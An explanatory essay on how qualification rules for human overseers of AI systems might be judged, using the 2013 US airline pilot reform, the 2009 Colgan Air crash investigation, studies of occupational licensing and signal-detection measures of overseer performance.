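# Qualification requirements for human overseers of high-stakes AI systems: what the pilot training rules show

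## What human overseers do and how their qualifications are set

A human overseer is a person assigned to watch an automated system and to correct, override or stop it when it goes wrong. Airlines and hospitals have relied on overseers for decades, and governments have long regulated who may do some of these jobs. Legislators are now extending this idea to artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the "necessary competence, training and authority". That wording doesn't specify how to measure competence, and it leaves open whether formally qualified people catch more of the machine's mistakes.

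Airline flying offers a large body of evidence on the second point. In 2010, the year after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, the US Congress passed a law generally requiring new airline first officers to have 1,500 hours of flying experience. The first officer is the second pilot, who shares the flying with the captain and spends much of the remaining time supervising the captain and the automation. The requirement took effect in August 2013, more than 13 years ago.

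### The overseer's task, step by step

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then watches what the intervention did. It helps to split assessment into noticing that something is off and working out what it is, because people can fail at either. The overseer then has five steps to carry out: monitor, notice, diagnose, decide, and intervene while there is still time.

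One of the paper's worked examples is a radiologist who reads head scans with an AI tool that looks for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability to each. The radiologist checks the scan against the tool's marks (monitoring), sees a bright patch that the tool has not marked (noticing), and works out whether it is blood or a scanner artefact (diagnosis). After judging whether the discrepancy endangers the patient, the radiologist overrides the tool and changes the report. If the same mistake keeps turning up, the radiologist can also report the pattern to people with wider powers, such as a clinical lead who can suspend the tool for that kind of case.

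A first officer goes through the same steps faster. If the autopilot keeps descending through the altitude the controller assigned, the first officer has to notice it on the altimeter, work out whether somebody entered the wrong figure or the autopilot is in an unexpected mode, decide whether to speak up or take the controls, and act before the aircraft hits terrain or another aircraft. A safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a self-driving car under test, may have a second or two for the whole sequence. That leaves time for hardly any diagnosis, so the driver brakes and finds out afterwards what the car had misread.

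The jobs also differ in how often the person has to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 work on law and security, uses the field's usual terms. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A radiologist who signs every report is in the loop, and the safety driver is on the loop. The work argues that a human inherently cannot approve every action of an AI agent that plans and acts across a long task, which makes the overseer's role more like the safety driver's.

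Mistakes with no visible signs are hard to catch even without time pressure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that did not show. When participants missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. Some failed to notice a defect because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed it, while others misread the evidence and failed to diagnose the problem.

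Qualifications can help with only part of what good oversight requires. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant information must reach overseers, who must detect it and interpret it correctly. Overseers then need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. Training and experience affect detection, interpretation and skill, but they don't help a radiologist whose hospital allows too little time per scan or an overseer who has no power to stop the system.

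### Two rates for judging an overseer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which enforces data protection law within the EU's own institutions, warned that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. Judging whether an overseer helps therefore requires measuring both the share of real errors that the overseer catches and the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. Where time matters, a correction that comes too late counts as a missed error.

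A hypothetical example shows why one number is not enough. A system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 wrong and 900 correct. In this example, every override either corrects a wrong output or makes a correct one wrong.

| Overseer | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct outputs overridden (of 900) | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 100 |
| Overrides everything | 100 (100%) | 900 (100%) | 900 |
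| Sparing | 60 (60%) | 18 (2%) | 58 |
| Suspicious | 85 (85%) | 90 (10%) | 105 |
| Skilled | 85 (85%) | 18 (2%) | 33 |

Neither the catch rate nor the number of wrong overrides is enough to judge an overseer, because someone who overrides everything would score best on the first and someone who does nothing would score best on the second. The suspicious overseer catches 85 errors out of 100 but leaves more mistakes than the system would have made unsupervised. Correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that the overseer's wrong overrides outnumber the errors caught.

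The last column counts all mistakes equally, though they are seldom equally bad. If a missed error does ten times the damage of a wrong override, the suspicious overseer's weighted total is 15 × 10 + 90 = 240 and the sparing one's is 40 × 10 + 18 = 418, so the suspicious overseer does less damage. A missed haemorrhage might well do roughly ten times the damage of a needless second look at a scan. This calculation requires knowing both error rates.

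They also separate two things that a course or a licence might change. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, borrow the distinction from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors. Response bias is how readily the person reports one on given evidence. The usual index of sensitivity is

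d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-override rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the sparing overseer d′ is 0.25 + 2.05, or about 2.3. For the suspicious one it is 1.04 + 1.28, again about 2.3. These two are equally good at telling right from wrong, and they differ only in how much evidence they want before they act. The skilled overseer's d′ is about 3.1. So if a training course turned sparing overseers into suspicious ones, their catch rate would jump from 60% to 85% without any gain in discernment, and an evaluation that looked only at catches would call the course a success.

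Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It pulls an overseer towards the first row of the table. It affects specialists too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The opposite failing is to trust the machine so little that one redoes all its work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the trade-off between the two as a main concern of research on automation. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), training overseers and showing them how confident the system is both seem to help inconsistently. A missed error does not by itself prove automation bias. The radiologist may have checked carefully but lacked the knowledge to see the bleed, in which case a warning against complacency would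 not address the problem.

Measuring either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, but in daily work the errors that everyone missed go unrecorded. Testers can get around this by inserting known faults, called seeded errors, into the work and checking whether the overseer catches them. Regulators may accept less rigorous tests. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests of compliance with the AI Act will fall somewhere between simple checklists, which a certificate on file can satisfy, and experiments on how well the oversight works.

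### Five kinds of requirement

Qualification rules come in five main kinds, each establishing something different about a person. An experience requirement sets how much work, usually counted in hours, a person must have done before taking the post. An inspector can verify the total from a logbook, but it is weak evidence of what the person learned. A training requirement means completing a prescribed course. Certification formally confirms, usually after an examination, that the person meets a standard, though strictly speaking it shows only how they performed on the day of the test. A formal education requirement asks for a degree or diploma as evidence of years of broader study. Periodic rechecking requires people to demonstrate their skill again at intervals, and it is the only one of the five that can detect when a skill has faded.

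Courses and examinations should cover different material depending on who the overseer is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A radiologist is a domain expert, but a medical degree does not guarantee knowledge of how image classifiers tend to fail.

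Regulators can also choose whether to require a number of training hours or a level of performance. Under a competency-based standard, a person qualifies by showing the required performance, however many hours it took to learn. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, wanted the new US pilot course to work that way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2013) declined in its final rule, though it endorsed the approach for airlines' own programmes. It reasoned that an airline trains and evaluates the same pilots over several years and can adjust its training if results are poor, whereas certification is typically a single evaluation. It added that several types of school and company would teach the course, and that fixed hours would keep them consistent. The argument has some force, but it implies that hours are a substitute for repeated measurements of performance,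 which the certifying agency is not in a position to make.

### The US pilot rules before and after 2013

Until August 2013, US regulations required far less of a first officer than of a captain. A captain needed an airline transport pilot (ATP) certificate, the highest US pilot certificate, which requires 1,500 flight hours, a minimum age of 23, and a written and a practical test. On most airline flights, a first officer could serve with a commercial pilot certificate and an instrument rating, the qualification for flying by instruments alone. The commercial certificate requires at least 250 hours, or 190 through certain approved schools. The FAA's *Aeronautical experience* (2025) still lists the 250-hour minimum. Regional airlines, which fly smaller aircraft on shorter routes and hire many new pilots, commonly accepted pilots with as little as 250 hours, according to the Air Line Pilots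 Association (ALPA, 2026), a union that strongly supports the present rule.

Two sections of the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010 changed this. Section 216 required every airline pilot to hold an ATP certificate by 2 August 2013, whether or not the FAA had written a regulation by then. It also called for multi-engine experience and pre-employment screening. Section 217 set the ATP minimum at 1,500 flight hours and required the FAA to ensure that applicants could work in a crew, in bad weather and at high altitude. The FAA could credit specific academic courses toward the 1,500 hours if this would improve safety more than requiring the full hours. American Eagle Airlines asked for an exemption for serving first officers who already had 1,000 hours in their type of aircraft, but the FAA replied that the Act left it no latitude to grant one.

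The FAA used the academic exception to create the restricted ATP certificate. Military pilots can obtain it with 750 flight hours, graduates of approved bachelor's programmes in aviation with 1,000, and graduates of approved two-year aviation programmes with 1,250. Pilots with 1,500 hours can obtain it at 21 rather than waiting until 23 for the full certificate. Holders must pass the same tests as other ATP applicants and may not serve as airline captains. The FAA refused similar credit to independent flight academies and flight instructors. It also rejected an advisory committee's proposal to give extra weight to more relevant flying, saying that this would be too burdensome to administer and that the Act did not permit it.

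The 1,500 flight hours that the 2013 rule requires can vary widely in relevance. At least 50 must be in multi-engine aeroplanes, and up to 25 of those can be in a full flight simulator. Ameriflight, a cargo carrier, objected that the other 1,450 could be in a single-engine aeroplane. The FAA agreed that multi-engine time alone does not guarantee competence, and pointed to the other parts of the reform.

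The most important of these was a new course that candidates must finish before taking the ATP written test. It consists of 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators. The classroom hours cover aerodynamics (8), weather (2), airline operations, including automation (14), and leadership, teamwork and safety culture (6). At least six of the simulator hours cover stalls, upset recovery and bad weather, in a machine that represents an aircraft of 40,000 pounds or more. The rest cover navigation computers and the autopilot. The course lets candidates experience the critical events while an instructor explains them, but does not require them to perform the manoeuvres to a set proficiency.

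First officers also had to obtain a type rating, a qualification for the particular model they fly, by passing the same practical test as captains. The FAA reasoned that both pilots now take turns flying and monitoring, so the first officer needs to handle the aircraft as well as the captain does.

The last provision dealt with a side effect of the Act. Under the old rules, a pilot who joined an airline with minimum hours flew more than 1,000 hours beside captains before becoming eligible to be one. A pilot who arrived with 1,500 hours from elsewhere could become a captain without that experience, and an airline might pair two people who were both new to airline work. The FAA therefore required captains to have 1,000 hours in airline or comparable operations, with up to 500 hours' credit for some military flying. AVweb's *New Rule Lets Military/Part 135 Pilots Apply More Hours Toward ATP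 Rating* describes a later rule that expanded the types of military and charter flying that count.

Set out by kind of requirement, the change for first officers on most airline flights was this:

| Kind | Before August 2013 | Under the 2013 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 250 hours (190 through certain approved schools) | 1,500 hours, or 750, 1,000 or 1,250 with a restricted ATP; 50 in multi-engine aeroplanes |
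| Training | Airline's own initial training | The same, after a separate course of 30 classroom and 10 simulator hours |
| Certification | Commercial certificate and instrument rating | ATP or restricted ATP, and type rating |
| Formal education | None | None, but an approved aviation degree lowers the hours |
| Periodic rechecking | Airline's recurrent training and checks | Airline's recurrent training and checks |

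The "1,500-hour rule" is a misleading name for a reform that combined an hours minimum with new training and a harder certificate. Any comparison of airline safety before and after 2013 measures their combined effect. The changes also took effect on different dates. The training course became compulsory only for people who took the written test after 31 July 2014, and earlier test results stayed valid for two years, so until August 2016 an airline's class of new pilots could include some who had not taken the course. First officers already in their jobs had until January 2016 to obtain the type rating.

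## How a qualification requirement could raise or lower the quality of oversight

Each part of the 2013 pilot reform could affect an overseer's work differently, and some of these effects could make the work worse. Each effect would also produce a different pattern in the data, so an investigator may be able to tell them apart.

### How a requirement could help

A qualification requirement could improve oversight through what people learn while qualifying. A pilot who has practised stall recovery, or a radiologist who has studied how image classifiers fail, should be better at telling a wrong output from a right one, which would raise d′. The same person should then score higher on a test after the course than before it, with the largest gains on the material the course covered.

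A requirement can also raise average quality by screening out people who would have made worse overseers, even if nobody learns anything by preparing for it. If screening works, exam results or logged hours should predict how well people later do the job. Hours look like a weak screen, because anyone with enough time and money can accumulate them. According to an analysis in The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, an airline career outside the military route is now most accessible to people who are independently wealthy or willing to endure several years of struggle, and many capable people have better options.

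The last benefit is that a qualification requirement may make overseers more willing to speak up. An overseer may see a danger but keep quiet for fear of losing the job. A pilot at Colgan Air, the regional airline whose aircraft crashed near Buffalo in 2009, recalled reporting fatigue after several 16-hour duty days. He said the company's leadership suggested falsifying his duty records so that he could complete one more flight. The Air Current argues that pilots whom an airline can easily replace may hesitate to raise safety concerns, and that the 1,500-hour rule may have helped indirectly by making pilots harder to replace. If so, a requirement that makes overseers harder to replace should lead them to refuse more unsafe orders, even if it doesn't help them notice more dangers. This benefit should shrink once qualified people become plentiful, however skilled they are.

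### How a requirement could do harm

A qualification requirement can make overseers scarcer, which strengthens their position but leaves fewer of them to do the work. Suppose a hospital network has ten people who can each check 100 AI outputs a day, and they catch 70% of the errors. A new certificate requirement raises the catch rate to 85% but leaves only eight people qualified. They check 800 of the day's 1,000 outputs, so they catch 68% of all the errors, slightly fewer than before. If they try to check all 1,000, they each have a fifth less time per output.

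Higher pay and training costs also leave airlines less money for other safety spending, such as maintenance and newer aircraft, The Air Current points out. If fares rise or routes close, some travellers will drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying.

Experience can also teach the wrong habits. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. A few of the signs they relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with years of experience on adult wards might misread them. Likewise, a pilot who has logged 1,500 hours mostly alone in a light aircraft may have learned to fly without telling anyone what they are doing, which is a bad habit in a two-person cockpit.

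Finally, a certificate can create false confidence. An employer may drop its own tests because the staff are certified, or a regulator may accept the certificate as proof that oversight works. Overseers may trust their own judgement more than the share of errors they catch warrants.

| Possible effect | What the evidence should show if it is real |
|---|---|
| Learning | The same person's d′ rises after training, most of all on the failures that the training covered |
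| Screening | Exam results or hours at entry predict later performance |
| Standing to refuse | Overseers refuse or stop work more often, with no change in what they notice |
| Fewer overseers | Vacancies and workload rise, and the share of all errors caught falls |
| Higher cost | Spending on other safeguards falls, or customers switch to riskier substitutes |
| Old habits | People with more hours in a different setting train more slowly or make characteristic mistakes |
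| False assurance | Employers and regulators test less after certification, and confidence runs ahead of catch rates |

Several of these effects can happen at once and cancel out. If the number of accidents doesn't change after a new rule, the rule may have had no effect, or overseers may have been better trained but working longer shifts.

### When experience builds skill

An experience requirement assumes that people get better with practice. Kahneman had shown in experiments that intuitive judgement is often flawed, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what is about to happen. People must also be able to learn those cues through prolonged practice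 with quick, unambiguous feedback. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, most researchers now agree that expertise appears only under identifiable conditions.

These conditions partly explain which professions have real experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor might be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at detecting fraud, despite having equal experience in both. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is typical, and that neither professionals nor the people observing them can easily tell where it ends.

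Feedback can also be misleading. One of the paper's examples is an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease, so more practice would only have made him more confident.

Only some parts of an overseer's job meet the conditions for learning from experience. A first officer who lands badly knows it at once. Pilots learn much less from monitoring, because the automation works on most flights and a pilot who barely glanced at the altimeter arrives as safely as one who checked it constantly. After hundreds of uneventful hours, a pilot can come to believe that checking is unnecessary. Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms need human supervision but that people become more passive and less vigilant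 when an algorithm is in charge. A radiologist who wrongly accepts an AI's all-clear may not find out for months, if ever. For AI overseers, a software update can also change which signs of trouble are reliable.

Beginners can sometimes learn what experts know without having the same experience. The neonatal nurses could not at first explain their judgements, but researchers identified the cues they relied on by asking about specific incidents, then turned those cues into a course for new nurses. Where experts' knowledge can be written down like this, a training requirement may provide much of the benefit expected from an experience requirement.

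### A failure that comes once in 10,000 hours

Rare failures expose the limits of counting hours. If a failure strikes at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that a person meets at least one in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt).

For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours, 1,500 hours give λt = 0.15 and P = 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%. About six out of seven people who satisfy the requirement have therefore never seen the failure. Only about 1% have seen it at least twice, so hardly anyone has had a chance to improve on their first response. A person needs about 6,900 hours for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about 30,000 hours for a 95% chance.

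The same formula gives the effect of raising the minimum from 250 hours to 1,500 for failures of different rarity:

| Failure occurs once in | Chance of having met it by 250 hours | By 1,500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 hours | 22% | 78% |
| 10,000 hours | 2.5% | 14% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The extra 1,250 hours make the biggest difference for failures that happen about once in 1,000 hours, because most pilots with 250 hours have already met the common failures and most with 1,500 still haven't met the very rare ones. The figures overstate a pilot's chance of having met a failure if some of the hours were on equipment that can't fail in that way. For example, time in a light aircraft without an autopilot gives no chance of meeting an autopilot failure.

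An instructor with a simulator can present the once-in-10,000-hours failure twenty times in a week, as often as it would occur on average in 200,000 hours of ordinary work. The trainee learns within minutes whether the response was right, which is the kind of prompt feedback Kahneman and Klein call for. But instructors can stage only failures somebody has thought of, and trainees in a simulator expect trouble. Experiments can test how well such practice carries over to a failure that comes as a surprise. Ordinary hours still provide things that staged failures lack, such as familiarity with normal operation, which a person needs in order to notice anything abnormal.

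### The economics of licensing

Occupational licensing laws bar people from doing a job unless they meet set requirements. Nearly 30% of US workers need a licence, so economists have had many chances to study whether these laws improve quality.

The case for licensing rests on the difficulty buyers have in judging quality. A passenger, for example, cannot assess the first officer before boarding. When buyers can't tell good work from bad, they won't pay extra for good work, and the better providers may leave the market. The economist Hayne Leland showed in a 1979 model how a minimum standard can counter this. In Carl Shapiro's 1986 model, licensing benefits some buyers at the expense of others, who would have been content with a cheaper service and now pay more. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that professions use licensing to keep out competitors and raise their own incomes, with little or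 no gain in quality. The same accusation has also been made in the lobbying over the pilot rule.

Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, argues that requiring an extra year of study can lower the quality of a profession that already has an examination. Weak candidates who give up because of the extra year would mostly have failed the examination anyway, so losing them doesn't improve the profession. Losing strong candidates, who often have the best alternatives elsewhere, makes it worse.

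Barrios tested this on US accountants, whose case resembles the pilots' because the new rule also required more hours and left their content largely open. Starting with Florida in 1983, states raised the education requirement for certified public accountants from 120 to 150 semester hours, roughly from four years of college to five. States acted in different years, so he could compare universities where the rule had taken effect with others where it had not. The number of first-time exam candidates fell by 15%, and the rule deterred both the kind of candidates who pass all four sections at one sitting and the kind who fail all four. Using the online résumés of more than 23,000 accountants, he found no significant difference between those subject to the rule and those who were not in how quickly they were promoted or how long they stayed with a firm. Promotion is an indirect measure of whether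 an accountant catches false accounts, but it can reveal some differences, since accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster in the same data.

### What licensing did in other occupations

Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, measured the quality of dentistry more directly, using the US Air Force's dental examinations of recruits who grew up in states with stricter or looser licensing. According to *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), an NBER summary of an earlier version, the strictest states failed more than a fifth of exam candidates and made it hard for dentists from other states to move in. Recruits from those states did not have better teeth. Going from the loosest regulation to the strictest raised prices by 14 to 16%, and dentists in strict states earned 10% more. Every state in the comparison licensed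 its dentists, so the study cannot show what would happen without licensing.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than a million requests for home services, such as plumbing and painting, on an online platform. It scored how strict each state's licensing rules were for each occupation. An increase of one standard deviation in strictness, for example from the average to a regime like Rhode Island's for plumbers, who need five years' experience and two exams, was associated with 2.2% fewer quotes per job and 3.2% higher prices. It had no detectable effect on the share of customers who gave five stars, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain of much more than one percentage point. However, customers can rate only what they see. The paper acknowledges that a homeowner may not discover a roofer's skipped safety measures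 until much later, and that its data may miss very rare but costly mistakes. Oversight exists to prevent such mistakes, so the study is weaker evidence about licensing pilots than about licensing painters.

US states relaxed their teacher licensing rules when testing centres closed in 2020, which provides evidence of what happens when a qualification requirement is loosened. *Teacher Licensure and Workforce Quality* (Chi, Bacher-Hicks and colleagues, 2024) found that the first teachers hired on emergency licences in Massachusetts did about as well as their traditionally licensed peers. Later recruits did worse. *Good Intentions, Worrisome Results*, by NCTQ, a US group that campaigns for higher standards in teaching, describes a follow-up by researchers at CALDER, an education research centre. Primary pupils of the later emergency-licensed teachers fell behind in mathematics by about as much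 as pupils of a first-year teacher trail those of a fifth- or sixth-year one, though reading scores showed no difference. Of the earliest applicants, 60% had already passed their first licensing tests, against about half that share in later cohorts. The first results therefore made the waiver look better than it was, because many of the people who used it early were nearly qualified already. Early results from any change in entry rules can mislead in this way until the mix of applicants has adjusted.

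Most studies of licensing do not find clear benefits. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) cites a 19-study review by the Mercatus Center, a research institute that generally favours lighter regulation. Three studies found that licensing improved outcomes for consumers, four found harm, and the other 12 were unclear, mixed or neutral.

The best evidence that a qualification requirement can raise quality comes from midwives, whom 22 US states began to license between 1900 and 1940. Early in this period, most women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife in charge, so researchers can link the attendant's qualifications to the outcome unusually closely. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared death rates in each state before and after its law with the trend elsewhere. Licensing cut deaths from pregnancy and childbirth by 7 to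 8%. Midwives attended perhaps 40% of births before the First World War, so if that share held steady, deaths among their own patients fell by about 18%. A general improvement in hygiene would also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, but those did not fall when the laws came in.

Even the least demanding laws cut deaths by about 5%. Under these laws, in eight of the 18 states with usable data, a midwife could qualify after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Laws that required graduation from a midwifery school appeared to do more, but Anderson and colleagues could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. The fall in deaths was about 9% in towns, where officials enforced the laws more strictly, and under 4% in the countryside, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Midwives were typically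 taught to keep their hands clean, leave a normal birth alone, and call a doctor when something looked wrong. Knowing when to call a doctor is close to an overseer's job of noticing trouble and escalating it in time.

The midwives' success is compatible with the accountants' disappointing results because the two requirements differed. Midwives had previously been unregulated, and their training dealt directly with infection, the largest single cause of the deaths. Accountants already had to pass a demanding exam, and the new rule added a year of study in almost any subject. The pilot reform resembled the accountants' rule in its loosely specified extra hours and the midwives' training in its short course on particular dangers. This evidence suggests that the course is more likely than the extra hours to have improved how pilots respond in an emergency.

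## What crash investigations say about the overseer's qualifications

The crash that led to the 1,500-hour rule happened on the night of 12 February 2009, when a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo hit a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one person inside the house. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent a year on the case. Its report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), uses the flight recorders to trace, almost second by second, how two qualified pilots lost control of an aircraft that had nothing wrong with it.

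### The last 45 seconds

The trouble began with a target landing speed that did not match the stall warning's setting, which neither pilot noticed. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and ice can make this happen at a higher speed. The aircraft, a Bombardier Q400, therefore has a switch for icing conditions that makes the stall warning go off at a speed about 15 knots higher. The crew had turned it on. But when the first officer requested landing speeds from the airline's data service, she left out the keyword for icing, so the service returned 118 knots instead of 138. The captain did not question the figure. The stall warning would now go off at about 131 knots, before the aircraft had slowed to 118.

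At 10:16 p.m. the captain, who was flying, cut the power to near idle to slow down for landing. As the speed fell, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft at 2,300 feet. A red and black bar marking the stall-warning speed began to rise on both pilots' airspeed displays. For 18 seconds neither of them mentioned it. The first officer was busy with the landing gear, the propeller controls, a radio frequency and the flaps, which drew her eyes away from the display. The NTSB could not establish where the captain was looking. Less than a second before the stall warning, the first officer said "uhhh". She may have just noticed the bar, or she may have been starting a checklist.

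The stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, then went off, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was not yet stalling and was flying at least 20 knots above its stall speed. The captain needed to push the column forward and apply full power. He added some power but pulled the column back with 37 pounds of force, which stalled the wing. A second device, the stick pusher, activated three times to push the column forward and lower the nose. He pulled against it each time, eventually with 160 pounds of force. The first officer raised the flaps on her own initiative, which increased the speed the aircraft needed to keep flying. She did not call "stall" or suggest a correction. The recording ends 27 seconds after the warning began.

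The pilots therefore failed at two of the overseer's steps. They did not notice the falling speed, and they did not work out what the warning meant. About a month later, another Colgan crew also failed to notice their speed falling, on an approach to Burlington, Vermont. They lost track of the same switch, missed the rising bar and set off the stick shaker, but the captain pushed forward, applied full power and landed safely. Evidently the Buffalo pilots were not the only ones who could miss the bar, and a correct response to the warning was enough to recover.

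### Hours, tests and sleep

Both pilots had more than 1,500 hours when they crashed, but neither had that many when Colgan hired them:

| | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight hours when hired | 618 | 1,470 |
| Of these, hours in real instrument conditions | 38 | 6 |
| Total flight hours at the crash | 3,379 | 2,244 |
| Hours on the Q400 | 111 | 774 |
| Pilot certificate | ATP | Commercial |

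The 1,500-hour rule governs who may start the job. Had it been in force, the captain would have needed another 882 hours before joining Colgan and the first officer another 30. Critics of the rule often cite the pilots' hours at the time of the crash instead. AVweb's *NTSB Nominee Landsberg Faces Senate Hearing* quotes a 2010 blog post in which Bruce Landsberg, later a nominee to the NTSB's board, correctly noted that both pilots had far more than 1,500 hours by then.

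The first officer, a flight instructor in Arizona, would have needed only a short delay to fly another 30 hours. The rule's effect on the captain is harder to judge. He might have become a better pilot in the extra 882 hours, given up on an airline career, or joined Colgan later with the same weaknesses. He would probably have met the separate 2013 requirement that captains have 1,000 hours of airline experience, because he flew about 1,700 hours at Colgan before becoming a captain (his total hours minus his hours at hiring and his hours in command).

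The first officer's case also shows that total flight hours can be a poor measure of relevant experience. During the descent she told the captain that she had flown 1,600 hours around Phoenix, and that she had spent more time in icing conditions on her first day of supervised airline flying than in all the years before. However, she had flown in winter weather with Colgan before the crash, and the NTSB found that ice had barely affected the aircraft. The pilots had just remarked on the ice building up outside, which should have prompted them to check their landing speeds. Instead they had this conversation about her career, at an altitude where regulations forbid talk unrelated to the flight.

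The captain's test results were a clearer warning than his hours. Between 1991 and 2007 he failed his first attempt at four FAA flight tests: the instrument rating, two commercial qualifications and the ATP certificate. He passed each within six weeks. At the academy where he trained before joining Colgan, he received unsatisfactory grades in two simulator sessions for handling an approaching stall in the landing configuration, much the same situation he later faced near Buffalo. He also failed a routine check at Colgan in 2006. He had told Colgan about only one of his three earlier FAA failures, and the company had no formal programme for pilots who kept failing.

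A single failed test means little, since 28.5% of applicants for a first commercial certificate failed in 2008, as did 13.1% of applicants for an ATP certificate. The pilot's four failures are harder to dismiss. A pilot would fail all four first attempts about once in 2,800 cases, assuming that the results were independent and that each test had the 2008 failure rate for the nearest type of test. The NTSB observed that by the third failure his performance did not appear to be improving with experience. An instructor later found him "very rough" on the controls when practising recoveries in the Q400 simulator.

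But the examiner for his first Q400 proficiency check rated his simulator flying well above average, and colleagues described him as competent. Investigators read his file knowing that his last flight had ended in a crash, which makes any weakness look more predictive than it may have seemed at the time.

Both pilots had also slept poorly. The captain had probably spent the night in the crew room at Newark airport. He had logged into the company's scheduling system at 3:10 a.m. and had been awake for at least 15 hours by the time of the crash. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle by way of Memphis. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired them, but it could not determine how much fatigue contributed, and pilots who were not tired have made the same mistakes.

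The first officer seemed to have a cold as well. Before take-off she said she would not have made the trip if she had felt this way at home. Colgan let pilots call in sick without penalty, but if she had done so in Newark, she would have had to pay for a hotel. She had earned $15,800 the year before. The investigators did not think her symptoms directly affected her flying. Her remarks still show that a qualified overseer can have the formal right to refuse work and a strong financial reason not to use it.

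### What their training left out

The NTSB found that both pilots held the proper certificates and met every federal requirement. Both had practised responding to stall warnings several times at Colgan, without any recorded difficulty. The exercises differed from the real event in three ways that might explain the captain's confusion. Trainees knew that a stall warning was coming, whereas the real one was a surprise. They flew the exercise by hand, so they never experienced an autopilot disconnecting as the warning began. The simulator sessions also left out the icing switch, which had made the warning come early on the real flight.

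Airline training at the time covered the approach to a stall but not a full stall. Examiners expected pilots to recover with as little loss of altitude as possible, mainly by adding power. That technique no longer works once a wing has fully stalled, and the pilot has to lower the nose and accept losing altitude. Pilots who had practised only approach-to-stall recoveries could therefore have learned to prioritise keeping altitude, which would hurt them in a full stall.

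Training on the stick pusher was even less consistent. A Colgan check airman, an experienced pilot who tests others, said that about 75% of pilots who encountered the pusher in the simulator tried to override it. The captain therefore reacted to the pusher as many of his colleagues had, and stricter selection would not have been enough to prevent it. His first mistake is harder to blame on his training, because the NTSB concluded that the crew should have been able to recover from the initial warning by applying what they had been taught.

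Colgan's instructors discussed and assessed monitoring, but the company had no specific training in how to do it. A NASA scientist told the inquiry that this was typical of pilot training. The scientist explained that effective monitoring takes active effort because attention is limited and interruptions redirect it. Telling people to be vigilant is not enough, as the first officer's experience shows. Captains who had flown with her described her as a sharp monitor who stayed ahead of the aircraft, but during the crucial 18 seconds she was looking elsewhere because of her assigned tasks.

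### The NTSB's recommendations and Hersman's testimony

The NTSB made 25 new recommendations to the FAA, none of which called for a minimum number of flight hours. It wanted pilots to practise unexpected full stalls in which the autopilot disconnects, experience the stick pusher in a simulator, and take a leadership course before becoming captains. It wanted airlines to keep detailed training records and pass them to a pilot's next employer. It also repeated earlier requests that airlines check applicants' failed flight tests, give extra training to pilots with persistent weaknesses, and teach monitoring in a way that lets pilots demonstrate proficiency.

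Other recommendations would make the task easier for any overseer. Airspeed displays should show an amber band before the red one, and an audible alert should sound when speed falls too low. This alert might have drawn the first officer's attention back from the flaps. The 2013 reform's training course, which includes simulator sessions on stalls and upset recovery, follows the investigation's findings much more closely than the hours minimum does.

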